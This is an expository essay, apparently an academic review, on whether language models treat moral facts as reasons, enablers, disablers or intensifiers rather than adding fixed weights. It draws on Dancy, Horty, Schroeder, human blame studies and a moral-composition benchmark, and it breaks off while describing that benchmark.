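# Do language models distinguish reasons from background conditions and intensifiers in moral judgment?

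## Reasons, background conditions and intensifiers

In a moral judgment, some facts of the case count for or against what a person did, while others don't count either way themselves but determine whether another fact counts, or how much. Philosophers have developed this distinction in most detail in the debate over moral particularism, the view that sound moral thinking does not depend on general principles. The distinction applies to anyone or anything that gives moral verdicts, including language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. They give such verdicts when a user describes a quarrel, a medical decision or a crime and asks who was in the wrong.

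A model might distinguish between the roles that facts play in a moral judgment, or it might work as an additive judge, whose verdict is the sum of fixed weights, one for each fact present. For an additive judge, "she agreed", "he threatened her" and "the child was hurt" each raise or lower the total by a fixed amount, whatever the other facts are. The two ways of judging give the same answer in many everyday cases and differ most clearly in cases involving duress, consent and culpability (how far a person is answerable for a wrong).

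### Dancy's two examples

Jonathan Dancy, a leading defender of particularism, set out the roles of reasons, background conditions and intensifiers in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), using two short examples of practical reasoning. Vorobej (2012) goes through both premise by premise in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*. In one, a person has promised to do something. She did not promise under duress, she is able to do it, and there is no greater reason against doing it. So she ought to do it.

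All four facts help lead to the conclusion, but on Dancy's account only the promise is a reason, a fact that itself counts for or against an act. He calls a fact that counts for an act a "favourer". The absence of duress is not a favourer, since people don't acquire a reason to do something just because nobody is threatening them. Yet if someone had extorted the promise, Dancy holds, there would be no reason to keep it. The absence of duress is therefore an enabler, a background condition that must hold for another fact to be a reason but is not a reason itself. The threat would be a disabler, a condition whose presence stops another fact from being a reason at all. Dancy's *Moral Particularism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the promise and the absence of duress together do not make up a further reason.

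Vorobej corrects a detail in Dancy's account that affects how to read a written case. Dancy writes that "in the absence of" an enabler the promise would give no reason to act. Taken literally, that is wrong. If the premise that the promiser is able to act is left out, the promise still supports the conclusion. It loses that support only if the premise is false. So if a story never mentions duress, the promise still gives a reason to act, but it no longer does if the story mentions a threat.

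In Dancy's other example, a woman is in trouble and needs help, and only one person is nearby. Her need is a reason to help her. Being the only person nearby is not a reason to do anything by itself, but it strengthens the case for helping her, which makes it an intensifier. Vorobej defines an intensifier as a fact that is irrelevant to the conclusion by itself but, when combined with another fact that is relevant by itself, supports the conclusion more strongly than that other fact alone. If the combination gives weaker support instead, the added fact is an attenuator. Dancy's example of an attenuator is that the woman's trouble is all her own fault, which makes her need a weaker reason to help her but still a reason.

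We can tell an enabler from an intensifier by supposing the fact false. If there were ten other people on the street, the woman's need would still be a reason for each of them to help, so their absence is an intensifier. If the promise had been made at gunpoint, it would give no reason to act, so the absence of duress is an enabler. Enablers, intensifiers and their opposites are not themselves reasons. Chappell (2005), reviewing Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* under the same title, agrees with Dancy on this point but rejects much of the rest.

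The same fact can also be a reason, a stronger reason or no reason at all, depending on the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. If the audience will enjoy the joke, its funniness is a reason to make it, and the receptive audience is the enabler. If the mood in the room is too sombre, the chance to lift it intensifies that reason. If the joke would also be offensive, then on one reading its funniness is no reason at all, though someone else might say that the funniness still counts a little and the offence counts for more.

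### Outweighing a reason and cancelling it

Those two readings of the offensive joke correspond to two ways a reason can be defeated. A defeater is whatever defeats a reason or a rule, either by outweighing it or by cancelling it. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for a drink and comes across a road accident on the way. She ought to stop and help, even though this breaks the promise. The promise is still a reason, which is why she should telephone and why she owes the friend an explanation. Dancy makes the same point about the premise that there is no greater reason against the act, because a promise can be some reason to act even when there is more reason not to. If the friend had forced the promise out of her with threats, the threats would have cancelled the reason. The accident would then have nothing to outweigh, and she would owe him no explanation.

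The American philosopher John Pollock drew the corresponding distinction for reasons to believe something. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, he imagines someone who has seen a number of swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells her that not all swans are white. His statement is a rebutting defeater, a reason to deny her conclusion. Next Simon, whom she regards as very reliable, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. This is not evidence about the colour of swans, since an incompetent man can be right by accident, but it gives her a reason to doubt that Herbert's saying something makes it likely to be true. Simon's statement is an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt an inference that is not itself a reason to deny the conclusion.

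In Pollock's example, once Simon has undercut Herbert, Herbert's word no longer counts against the original conclusion, and it is reasonable again to believe that all swans are white. A defeater can itself be defeated, which restores whatever it had defeated. The same happens in ethics. A promise stops counting as a reason if the promiser says she gave her word at gunpoint, but it regains its full force if it turns out that she invented the gun.

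The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* connects the two literatures by matching a fact that disables a reason, in Dancy's sense, with Pollock's undercutting defeater. It adds the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an exclusionary reason, which fits less closely because it is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Dancy's own example of cancelling is also about belief. If a thing looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is no reason to think the thing is red, and is even a reason to think it is blue.

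In *On Coerced Promises*, Chwang gives two arguments against the view that duress outweighs a promise rather than cancelling it. On this view, which Chwang calls the counterbalancing picture, every promise counts, but the wrong of the coercion counts for more. One argument is that people value promising because it lets them take on an obligation by themselves, when they choose to. A promise that a mugger extracts does not do that, so the principle is "uncoerced promises bind", not "promises bind" with a countervailing principle about coercion.

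In Chwang's other argument, Amber wants to offer Beatrice a contract but is too lazy to deliver it, so she forces a passer-by, Carrie, to carry it over at gunpoint. Beatrice knows this and freely signs. Amber committed a serious wrong as a step in getting Beatrice's promise, so if coercion worked as a counterweight, it should count against the promise here too. But Beatrice is plainly still bound. Whether coercion undermines a promise depends on who was threatened, and no fixed weight for the word "gunpoint" could capture that. This argument seems stronger than the first because it does not depend on any theory of why promises matter.

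### A formula for the roles

A simple formula keeps the roles apart. Let the verdict on an act be

*V* = Σ (*g* × *m* × *w*)

where the sum runs over the reasons in the case, and each reason has its own gate, multiplier and weight. The weight *w* is positive for a reason in favour of the act and negative for a reason against it. The gate *g* is either 1 or 0. The multiplier *m* is a positive number, equal to 1 when nothing strengthens or weakens the reason. If *V* comes out above zero, the reasons favour the act on balance; if it comes out below zero because of moral reasons against the act, the act is wrong.

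| Role | Effect in the formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Adds a term with weight *w* | She promised |
| Enabler | Keeps the gate at 1 and adds no term | She promised freely |
| Disabler | Sets the gate to 0 | A mugger extorted the promise |
| Intensifier | Raises *m* above 1 | Nobody else is there to help |
| Attenuator | Lowers *m* to between 0 and 1 | The trouble is her own fault |
| Opposing reason that outweighs | Adds a larger term of opposite sign | There is an accident on the way |

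Each reason needs its own enabling conditions. In a case from Chwang, Arnold forces Bill to promise to help Charlie move house, and Charlie knows nothing of the threat. Bill's promise has no moral force, but Charlie, through no fault of his own, is now counting on him, and that is a separate reason for Bill to turn up. Duress stops the promise from being a reason, but not Charlie's reliance on it. Inability, by contrast, stops anything from being a reason to do the act. Dancy's remaining premise, that there is no greater reason against keeping the promise, describes how the reasons balance overall. Dancy calls it an enabler "of a rather different style", but it is not one by the definition above, because the promise remains a reason when the premise is false.

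When a reason has modest weight, an attenuator with a very small multiplier is hard to tell from a disabler, because both leave the reason with little or no weight. They are easier to distinguish when the reason's weight is very large, because even a tiny fraction of that weight can still change the verdict, while a disabler reduces it to zero.

An additive judge gives each fact, whether a promise, a threat or an empty street, the same weight in every case. No fact can turn another fact's weight on or off, or make it larger or smaller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes a closely related mistake that the philosopher Shelly Kagan calls the "additive fallacy": assuming that the difference a factor makes in one pair of cases is the difference it must make in others.

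The formula is a simplification. It can represent the drugged observer, for whom an object's looking red becomes evidence that it is blue, only by closing the gate on one reason and adding a new reason that points the other way. Particularists may well reject even a formula this simple, and some of their opponents would treat the gates as part of the reasons themselves.

### Wrongness and blame

The verdicts so far have been about the act, but people also judge the person who did it, and the two judgments can differ. For example, a nurse might give a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle. Giving that drug was the wrong thing to do, and she would have had every reason to stop if she had known what was in the bottle, but hardly anyone would blame her.

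A justification is a consideration that makes an act not wrong in the circumstances. An excuse reduces or removes blame for an act that remains wrong. Criminal-law theorists in the English-speaking world largely agree on this distinction. *Justification as Excuse Plus* (2025), an article in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, describes the structure of justification in terms that closely fit the formula. An act is justified only if there are reasons in its favour and the reasons against it do not defeat them. An act needs justification only if there is some reason against it. Drinking a glass of water normally needs no justification, but drinking the last water in a lifeboat does.

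A justification therefore changes the sum of reasons for and against an act. It may add a reason for the act that is heavy enough to stand against the reasons on the other side. An excuse leaves the sum as it was. The nurse's ignorance does not make the drug any less harmful to the patient or give the nurse a reason to administer it. It bears on a further judgment, about what the act shows of her and what others may fairly hold against her. On the usual view, this judgment also has a precondition, which is that the act was wrong, because otherwise there is nothing to blame anyone for or to excuse. A single rating from "perfectly fine" to "terrible" combines the two judgments. If the rating softens when a threat is added to the story, that might mean that the act was all right after all, or that it was just as bad but the person deserves some sympathy.

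### Duress, consent and culpability

Duress shows best how one fact can play different roles for different questions. Suppose a gunman threatens a bank clerk to make her promise to leave a side door unlocked the following week, and then the police arrest him. She is not bound to do it, because the threat is a disabler and prevents her promise from giving her a reason to keep it. Suppose instead that he threatens to shoot a customer unless she hands over the cash. Here the threat creates a weighty reason to hand it over, and she is justified in doing so because losing the money is the lesser evil. Finally, suppose he threatens to break her wrist unless she beats a colleague unconscious, and she does it. Her own safety is a reason in favour of the act, but it is outweighed because the harm she does is worse than the harm she avoids, so the act is still wrong. The threat nevertheless excuses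 her to some degree, and most people would blame her far less than they would a willing attacker.

Lawyers commonly class duress as an excuse and reserve "necessity" for the lesser-evil justification, but courts have often blurred the two, and case descriptions seldom specify which one is involved. Chwang also distinguishes coercion by a person from coercion by circumstances, either of which can be described as being "forced". A diabetic who urgently needs sugar may have no real choice but to promise a shopkeeper money tomorrow for orange juice today. He was coerced by circumstances, not by another person, and his promise is binding. A reader who reacts only to his desperation will wrongly conclude that he doesn't owe the money.

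Consent can remove a reason against an act. A dentist may not drill into the teeth of someone who has not agreed to it, but may be permitted to if the patient agrees. The agreement removes the objection that the dentist is invading someone's body without permission, so in the formula, consent is a disabler for that reason. It is not a reason to drill, and a dentist who drilled into a healthy tooth because the patient had agreed would have misunderstood the role of consent. Other reasons against drilling, such as pain, risk or uselessness, have their own gates and may still decide the matter.

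Consent itself needs enablers, and the most obvious is freedom from coercion. Chwang reports that no strand of thought in the very large literature on medical ethics defends coerced consent as valid. Duress therefore disables consent, and the objection that consent had removed applies again in full, much as the belief about white swans was restored once Simon had discredited Herbert. Duress does not always make the act wrong, however. Chwang gives the example of a child whose parent coerces her into agreeing to have her tonsils out. Her agreement should have no bearing on the surgeon's decision, but he may still be right to operate for other reasons.

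Facts about culpability, such as what a person knew, what she intended and how much control she had, bear mainly on blame. They usually change what others may hold against her without changing the reasons against the act. But someone else's fault can also affect the verdict on an act. In Dancy's example of an attenuator, a woman is to blame for the trouble she is in, and her fault weakens another person's reason to help her. The word "fault" in a case description therefore does not show what role the fact plays unless it is also clear whose fault it is and whether the judgment concerns an act or a person.

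A model can misunderstand the role of consent and still judge minor cases correctly. For example, it might treat "she consented" as a mitigating detail with a small, fixed weight. If a tattoo artist inks a small flower on a willing customer's shoulder, the model gives the right answer, because that weight is enough to outweigh the small objection to marking someone's body. If the customer instead asks for a design that covers her whole back, the tattoo causes far more pain and the objection grows, but the weight for consent stays the same. At some size of tattoo, the model will conclude that the artist has wronged an adult who freely asked for the work. If the model treated consent as a gate, consent would remove this objection entirely, whatever the tattoo's size. Only separate objections, such as a danger to her health, could still grow.

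The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the same model comfortably approves of a surgeon who removes a kidney from a willing donor to save a stranger's life. If the donor refuses instead, an additive model subtracts only the small weight it gave to consent, and if its margin of approval was larger than that, it still approves of removing the kidney. Giving consent more weight would not help, because the other facts add up to approval without it. To get both cases right, the model would have to count the cutting so heavily that it outweighed the stranger's life, and then give consent enough weight to restore approval. That would produce errors in other cases, because consent would then count as a powerful reason for doing pointless or harmful things to people. The model also mishandles coerced consent. It adds something for the agreement and subtracts something for the threat, when the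 agreement should count for nothing. These errors may not show up in cases like fillings and small tattoos, where giving consent a modest weight leads to the same answers as requiring it.

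## Whether the roles are really distinct, and how people use them

A tester needs a right answer before marking a model's answer about coerced consent as wrong. Philosophers mostly agree on the answers in clear cases, but they disagree about how the facts produce those answers. Some deny that enablers and disablers exist, and think Dancy has misdescribed parts of a reason as conditions outside it. Others accept that a threat changes how strong a reason a promise gives, but think that cancelling a reason is only weakening it a great deal. A tester who insisted on one of these descriptions would reward models for taking a side in an open debate.

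Psychologists have run experiments on how people use such facts when they blame one another. The results are relevant to what a tester can expect of a model that learned from human writing.

### Holism and atomism

Dancy's account rests on holism, the view that a fact's force as a reason can vary from case to case. The fact may count more, count less, not count at all, or count for the opposite side. Atomists think that if a fact is a reason in one case, it is a reason with the same strength and direction in every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, most ethical theorists seem to have assumed atomism until the end of the twentieth century, but holism may now be more widely accepted.

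An additive judge treats the plain facts of a story as an atomist treats reasons, but a careful atomist would not accept that "she promised" is a reason. On the atomist's reply to Dancy, "she promised" is shorthand for the full reason, that she freely gave a promise. The supposed enabler, that she promised freely, is therefore part of the reason. If a mugger extorted her promise, she did not give it freely, so there was never a reason that the threat could disable.

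According to Tsu's *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, Dancy denies that an enabler is part of the reason, since it can be present or absent independently. Tsu's example is a lie told in a bluffing game. That a statement is a lie normally counts against making it, but in the game it may count in favour. For Dancy, the same feature, being a lie, now has the opposite effect because of the setting. An atomist would say that the reason was always about lying to someone who expects the truth, and the other players don't expect it.

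One problem with the atomist's strategy is that the full reason keeps getting longer. It has to exclude threats, fraud, drugs and any other exceptions people think of, and it becomes hard to say what the exclusions have in common apart from being needed to get the right answer. Atomists can avoid the list by looking for a deeper reason that the surface facts only indicate. For example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, yet together they may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes heat more bearable. Atomists usually respond that neither is a basic reason. The basic reason not to run is how miserable it would be, and a given amount of misery counts the same in any weather.

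The most widely endorsed argument for holism concerns special relationships. Suppose a man can save either Christy or both Amelia and Bedelia, but not all three. If Christy is his daughter, it is permissible for him to save her. Holists explain this by treating parenthood as an amplifier (another word for intensifier), which makes his reason to save her at least as strong as his reason to save the other two.

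If parenthood is an extra reason with its own weight, as an atomist might answer, it counts for too much in minor cases. Suppose each life counts for 100. For Christy's life to match the other two, parenthood must add at least 100. It would then also add 100 when Christy has only grazed her knee, and her father could rightly fetch her a plaster while a stranger drowned. Treating parenthood as an amplifier avoids this result, because doubling a small reason leaves it small. The atomist can avoid it too, by making the extra reason "my daughter's life is at stake" and finding a different one for grazed knees, but that again writes the circumstances into the reason.

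Holists also disagree among themselves about how far a fact's force as a reason can change. Dancy's example of a complete reversal is enjoyment, which is normally a reason to help someone do what they enjoy, but is a reason not to help if they enjoy humiliating people. Ralf Bader and Garrett Cullity, both holists, deny that this is a genuine case of holism, though nobody in the dispute thinks that one should help.

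A holist can accept all of this without accepting particularism, whose distrust of general principles would make it hard to write an answer key in advance. Dancy thinks holism leads to particularism, but Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, challenges the particularists' use of context-dependent reasons and argues that their view conflicts with ordinary assumptions about what reasons are like. A tester can accept the general rule that threats disable promises, which is holist and easy to state.

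### Measuring a fact's weight from one pair of cases

Philosophers have long tested whether a factor matters by describing two cases that differ only in that factor. In the best-known pair, from James Rachels, two men each set out to drown a cousin. Smith drowns his, while Jones finds his already drowning and stands by until he is dead. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

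Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked the inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, he found that it relies on the unstated principle that if a factor ever matters, it must make a difference in every pair of otherwise similar cases. That principle in turn assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. Kagan objected that someone could describe another matched pair in which killing does seem far worse than letting die. If one pair were enough to settle the matter, the two pairs together would prove a contradiction. He also asked why the factors should add rather than multiply or combine in some other way.

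If moral factors multiply, one factor can cancel the effect of another. Suppose the seriousness of bringing about a death is the product of two numbers, one for how the death came about and one for whether the victim had a claim to protection. If a murderous attacker has lost that claim, the second number is 0, and killing him is no more serious than letting him die. A philosopher who looked only at attackers would wrongly conclude that the difference between killing and letting die never matters.

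Researchers can easily make the same mistake with language models. Suppose a researcher adds "she had agreed to it" to a story in which a man waves to his neighbour, and the model's rating doesn't change. The researcher might infer that the model ignores consent, but waving is unobjectionable even without her agreement. Her agreement would have mattered a good deal if the man had cut her hair. A change in the rating would be equally hard to interpret, because either a fixed weight or a gate could produce a change in a single pair of stories.

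Larger sets of cases are more informative, because fixed weights cannot produce every pattern. Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, gives a proof for the simplest such pattern. Two villains each plan to flip one of two switches, and a bomb that would destroy all life on Earth goes off only if the switches end up in opposite positions. There is reason to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, and none if both do or neither does. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand for the two villains, each equal to 1 if he gets past and −1 if he doesn't, and suppose the verdict is "panic" when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is at least 0. The cases with both villains and with neither then require

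*w*₁ + *w*₂ < 0 and −*w*₁ − *w*₂ < 0.

Adding these gives 0 < 0, so no weights work. Moving the cut-off away from 0 doesn't help either, since a cut-off low enough for the two "panic" cases is too low for the others.

Defenders of addition can reply, as the atomist did, that the real reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, and that this reason has the same weight whichever villain causes it. Keeling accepts that this is a reasonable reply in such cases, but directs his main argument elsewhere.

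Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, shows how widely the reply applies. He argues that addition is compatible even with Kant's view that happiness makes things better when the person is virtuous and worse when the person is vicious. The two seem to conflict because happiness would need both a positive and a negative value, but Brown argues that this problem arises only when people add the values of overlapping parts. If they divide each situation into parts that don't overlap, they can find values for the parts that add up to almost any verdict.

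Made-up numbers show how. Let the four combinations be worth 6 (virtuous and happy), 2 (virtuous and unhappy), 0 (vicious and unhappy) and −5 (vicious and happy). Following Brown's definitions, the basic parts are facts about what is not the case:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| She is not both virtuous and happy | −5 |
| She is not both virtuous and unhappy | −1 |
| She is not both vicious and unhappy | 1 |
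| She is not both vicious and happy | 6 |

Each person makes three of these true. For someone virtuous and happy, the sum is −1 + 1 + 6, which is 6. For someone vicious and happy, it is −5 − 1 + 1, which is −5. The other two combinations also work, so Kant's view is additive after all.

Nobody deliberates in terms of such parts, and Brown himself concludes that additivity has no significance where only the whole situations can exist independently. His result matters for testing models because it shows that calling a model an additive judge is an empty claim until someone fixes the list of facts. If the list may include "she freely promised" as a single item, an additive judge can judge coerced promises correctly. The claim has content if the items are the separate statements in a case description, such as "she promised" and "he threatened her", each of which can appear without the other.

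### Cancelling a reason and weakening it

Even a holist may doubt that disablers differ in kind from attenuators. Schroeder (2008), in *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting*, bases this doubt on a standard example from epistemology. You are outside a library when Tom Grabit comes out, pulls a book from under his shirt, cackles and runs off. What you saw is a good reason to believe that Tom stole a book. But if Tom has an identical twin, Tim, many philosophers judge that what you saw is no reason at all to believe it was Tom, and they use the case to introduce undercutting defeat.

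Schroeder adds a third identical brother, Tam. If you still conclude that Tom was the thief, you are reasoning worse than you would have been if Tim were the only other suspect. So adding Tam must have weakened your reason, which means you still had some reason when there were only two brothers. A fourth brother would show that some of it remains with three, and so on. Schroeder suggests that a complete undercutter is the limit of this series, and that many apparent disablers are really strong attenuators.

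He attributes the contrary intuition to the way people talk. An all-knowing God could list endless considerations for and against any act, but people have time only for the weightiest. Listeners therefore assume that someone who mentions "a reason" means one worth considering, so a very weak reason sounds like no reason.

Schroeder also gives an account of attenuators, which weaken a reason. On this account, a reason's weight is the weight it would be correct to give it in deliberation, and an attenuator is a good reason to give it less. Tim's existence is a good reason to be careful about identifying Tom by sight. An offer of $1,000 to ignore what you saw is also a reason to give it less weight, but it is the wrong kind of reason and leaves your evidence as strong as before. The account also covers longer chains, such as when the twins' mother tells you that Tim is in Thailand. Your evidence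 against Tom then regains its strength, but it weakens again if she is a notorious liar.

The argument is persuasive about Tom because each extra brother makes it less likely that Tom was the thief. It is less persuasive about promises. If a gunman forces a woman to promise him money, adding a second gunman doesn't seem to make her any less bound, as one would expect if the promise never bound her. Schroeder could answer that people don't notice when a tiny reason gets smaller, but his argument about the third brother relies on their noticing this. Threats do come in degrees, from a raised voice to a loaded gun, and his view that reasons weaken gradually fits the milder ones well.

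Ralf Bader's *Conditions, Modifiers, and Holism* (2016) defends separate roles for conditions (enablers and disablers) and modifiers (intensifiers and attenuators). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares conditions to on/off switches and modifiers to dimmers. An attenuator can weaken a reason so much that an observer might not be able to tell whether the reason still counts, but the attenuator is still a modifier rather than a condition.

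Reasons can still add up even if conditions and intensifiers play separate roles. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, argues that we can think of reasons as weighed on a scale even if their weights depend on context. His principle of "restricted addition" is that once all the conditions and modifiers are held fixed, basic reasons that don't overlap always add. The formula with gates and multipliers has the same structure, because it adds the reasons only after the other facts have been used to determine each one's weight. Overlapping reasons are excluded to avoid double counting. For example, "shooting Vic would cause him pain" and "shooting Vic would cause him severe pain" are both reasons not to shoot him, but their combined weight is not the sum of their individual weights.

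John Horty gave the distinction between outweighing and cancelling an exact form in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). He uses default logic, a system for reasoning with rules that hold unless something defeats them. For the promise to meet a friend, three rules are enough:

- Rule 1: if she promised to meet him, she is to meet him.
- Rule 2: if there is an accident on the way, she is to stop and help. Rule 2 ranks above rule 1.
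- Rule 3: if he extorted the promise, rule 1 is out.

A rule is triggered if its "if" part is true and no other rule has excluded it. For Horty, a reason is the "if" part of a triggered rule. When she comes across the accident, rules 1 and 2 are both triggered and conflict, and rule 2 overrides rule 1 because it ranks higher. Her promise is still a reason, but a defeated one. If the friend extorted the promise, rule 3 excludes rule 1 before their rankings are compared, so the promise is not a reason at all. If she invented the threat, a further rule could exclude rule 3, and rule 1 would apply again. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) uses such rules and rankings in software for a simulated delivery robot, which may have to choose between rescuing someone from a river and not knocking someone else off a bridge.

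In Horty's system, a promise can be a reason in one case and not in another, even though every rule is general. He also proposed that a reason whose weight falls below some threshold is not a reason, which would make exclusion an extreme form of weakening. Schroeder prefers to say that it is still a reason, but one nobody would bother to mention, partly because what is worth mentioning varies with the conversation.

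Joseph Raz's exclusionary reasons work differently from Horty's rule 3. Suppose a man promises his partner that he will spend his bonus with only their daughter's interests in mind. He then sees an espresso machine he would love. His enjoyment is still a reason to buy it and keeps its full weight, but his promise bars him from acting on that reason. Some philosophers doubt that exclusionary reasons exist. If they do, the verdict on buying the machine is the same whether the promise excludes his enjoyment or cancels it as a reason, so a tester could not tell which had happened from the verdict alone.

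### How people combine facts when they assign blame

People are an imperfect standard for moral judgment. Their verdicts on imaginary cases can change with the order in which they read the cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is also true of professional philosophers. Still, the human experiments can show whether ordinary people add up the facts or let some facts determine how others count.

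Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe set out the most explicit model of the second kind in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). In their path model, someone who notices that a norm has been broken asks whether a person caused it, and then whether that person did it intentionally. If the act was intentional, the judge considers the person's reasons, which may justify the act or make it worse. If it was unintentional, the judge asks whether the person had an obligation to prevent the outcome and the capacity to do so.

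If a woman pushes an old man to the ground on purpose, it matters a great deal whether she was getting him out of the path of a car. If she tripped and knocked him down, she had no reason for pushing him, and what matters is whether she was careless, for example by running down a crowded staircase while looking at her phone. Whether she could have been more careful is irrelevant if she pushed him deliberately. Intentionality therefore adds to blame and also determines which other facts affect it.

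Monroe and Malle tested this in three studies in *Two Paths to Blame* (2017). People relied on information about reasons when they took a violation to be intentional, and on information about preventability when they took it to be unintentional. They took longer to revise their judgment when new information forced them to switch from one path to the other. This delay is useful evidence about how people reach a judgment, whereas final blame ratings alone could more easily be explained by a weighted sum of factors that happened to give similar totals.

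Fiery Cushman's *Crime and Punishment* (2008) shows that a fact's influence also depends on which moral judgment people are asked to make. He gave people short stories and separately varied whether a character believed she would cause harm, whether she wanted to, and whether harm followed. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class, and in some versions the partner burns his hand. Some participants judged whether the act was wrong or permissible, and others judged how much blame or punishment the character deserved. Judgments of wrongness and permissibility depended mainly on the character's state of mind, while judgments of blame and punishment also depended on whether she had caused harm.

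Cushman's participants relied heavily on what a person knew when judging wrongness as well as blame, and the harmful result made a larger difference to blame than to wrongness. This doesn't fit neatly with the philosophical distinction between the two, on which facts about what a person knew bear mainly on blame. A researcher testing whether a model judges as people do therefore can't assume that people's judgments follow the philosophical distinction.

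Cushman also found a combination that fixed weights can't reproduce. A runner tries to kill a rival by putting something in his food, wrongly believing that the rival is allergic to it. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in another he dies from an allergy to something else that the runner had nothing to do with. People punished the runner less when the rival died than when he lived. Yet people punish an attacker more when he does cause a death. A single weight for "the rival died" would have to be negative in the first comparison and positive in the second. An atomist would naturally say that the relevant fact is "the runner killed him", and could accommodate the result.

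Robert Woolfolk, John Doris and John Darley studied constraint in *Identification, Situational Constraint, and Social Cognition* (2006). In three experiments, people read about Bill, who kills his friend Frank after discovering that Frank is having an affair with Bill's wife. The researchers varied how far outside forces compelled Bill to shoot and how far he identified with the killing, meaning he wanted to do it and accepted it as his own act. In the most extreme version, kidnappers give Bill a drug that makes him obey completely, and he watches his hand raise the pistol and fire with no sense of moving it.

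Even then, people held Bill more responsible if he had wanted Frank dead than if he was horrified. If complete lack of control simply disabled responsibility, his wishes should have made no difference, because there would have been no responsibility for them to increase. People may treat constraint as evidence that an act doesn't reflect what the person wants, which it normally is, but not when Bill wanted Frank dead. Or the participants may have used the responsibility scale to express disapproval of Bill's attitude. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right. Either way, a model that gives the willing Bill a higher score matches the participants' judgment, whether or not that judgment is sound.

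### Predictions that survive the dispute

We can compare the two sides of the philosophical dispute directly using four cases, which vary whether a woman promised a man money and whether he threatened her at the time. Any threat is now over, so she has nothing to fear if she keeps her money. The question is how strong a reason she has to pay.

| Case | Holist's description | Atomist's description | Reason to pay |
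|---|---|---|---|
| Promise, no threat | The promise is a reason | The free promise is a reason | Strong |
| Promise, threat | The threat disables the promise | There is no free promise | None |
| No promise, threat | There is nothing to disable | There is no free promise | None |
| No promise, no threat | There is no promise | There is no free promise | None |

The accounts' descriptions differ in every row, but the last column is the same for all of them. Schroeder could accept that column if "none" in the second row were changed to "very little." On all of the accounts, the promise should make a large difference without the threat and little or none with it.

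An additive judge must give the promise the same effect with or without the threat, so graded answers would show that it is adding, but yes-or-no answers might not. If a promise counts for 1, a threat counts for −1, and the judge answers "yes, she should pay" only when the total is above 0, it gets all four cases right. But if the promise is a solemn one about something important and counts for 5, the same threat leaves a total of 4, and the judge wrongly answers that she should pay the man who extorted the promise.

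Several other predictions don't depend on whether the roles are really distinct. A threat should remove the force of a promise made to the person who made the threat, but not separate reasons such as an innocent person's reliance. Discovering that there was never a threat should restore that force. A fact such as being the only person nearby should matter more when the need is great and not at all when there is no need. Atomists would expect the same results, but would describe them by listing different complete reasons in each case.

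A tester can't treat one particular label as correct. If a model calls the absence of a threat "part of the reason she should pay", not all philosophers would consider that a mistake. A tester also can't require the model to give a disabled reason exactly zero weight, since Schroeder's arguments leave room for it to keep a little.

The wording of the question also needs care, because reasons may have more than one kind of weight. Joshua Gert and others distinguish a reason's power to make an act permissible from its power to make it required. In an example with illustrative numbers, avoiding severe burns has a permitting weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, while saving a child from a fire has 100 of each. A bystander may therefore either stay out of the fire or go in. If each reason had only one weight, 500 against 100, he would be required to stay out. Similarly, a gunman's threat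 may make it permissible for a clerk to hand over the cash without making it wrong for her to refuse. Asking a model only "what should she do?" won't show whether it thinks the threat permits her to hand over the cash or requires her to.

For judgments of blame, the human results provide a second standard, which sometimes conflicts with the philosophical one. If total loss of control removes responsibility, the drugged Bill is equally blameless whether he hated Frank or loved him, but the participants did not judge the two cases alike. When the standards conflict, a tester has to decide beforehand whether the model should be right or judge as people do.

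## The view that models add up morally loaded details

Language models learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. In that text, stories about threats, lies and injured children mostly lead to condemnation, and stories about rescues and kept promises mostly lead to praise. A model could therefore get many everyday verdicts right by learning how good or bad each detail usually sounds (its moral charge) and adding up the charges. It would learn that promises sound good and threats sound bad, but not that a threat can cancel the obligation to keep a promise.

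If models add up morally loaded details, their verdict on a combination of details should follow from their verdicts on each detail alone. Adding a detail that sounds morally bad should also make the verdict harsher, and adding one that sounds good should make it more favorable, even when the detail has no bearing on what anyone ought to do. Researchers have found some support for both predictions. But a competent judge also changes a verdict when a new detail is relevant, so studies that add irrelevant details are the most informative.

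### Adding up a person's deeds

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's judgment of a person follows from its judgments of that person's separate acts. Its benchmark, Moral Composition Arena, contains 229 one-sentence descriptions of acts, mostly from published psychology experiments. For example, one person gives a homeless person a spare sandwich, another pulls a stranger and a baby from a burning car, and a judge takes bribes and sends innocent people to jail.

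Ten models from nine companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read about pairs of people. Each person was described by one act, and the models chose the morally better person in each pair. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected.

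They then described 160 people by two acts each. They used 20 of the acts, covering five areas of morality (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) at four levels (extreme wrong, minor wrong, minor virtue and extreme virtue). They formed every possible pair of acts from different areas, and the models compared the resulting people in the same way as before. The models made 29,134 choices in all, 12,000 of them about people with two acts.

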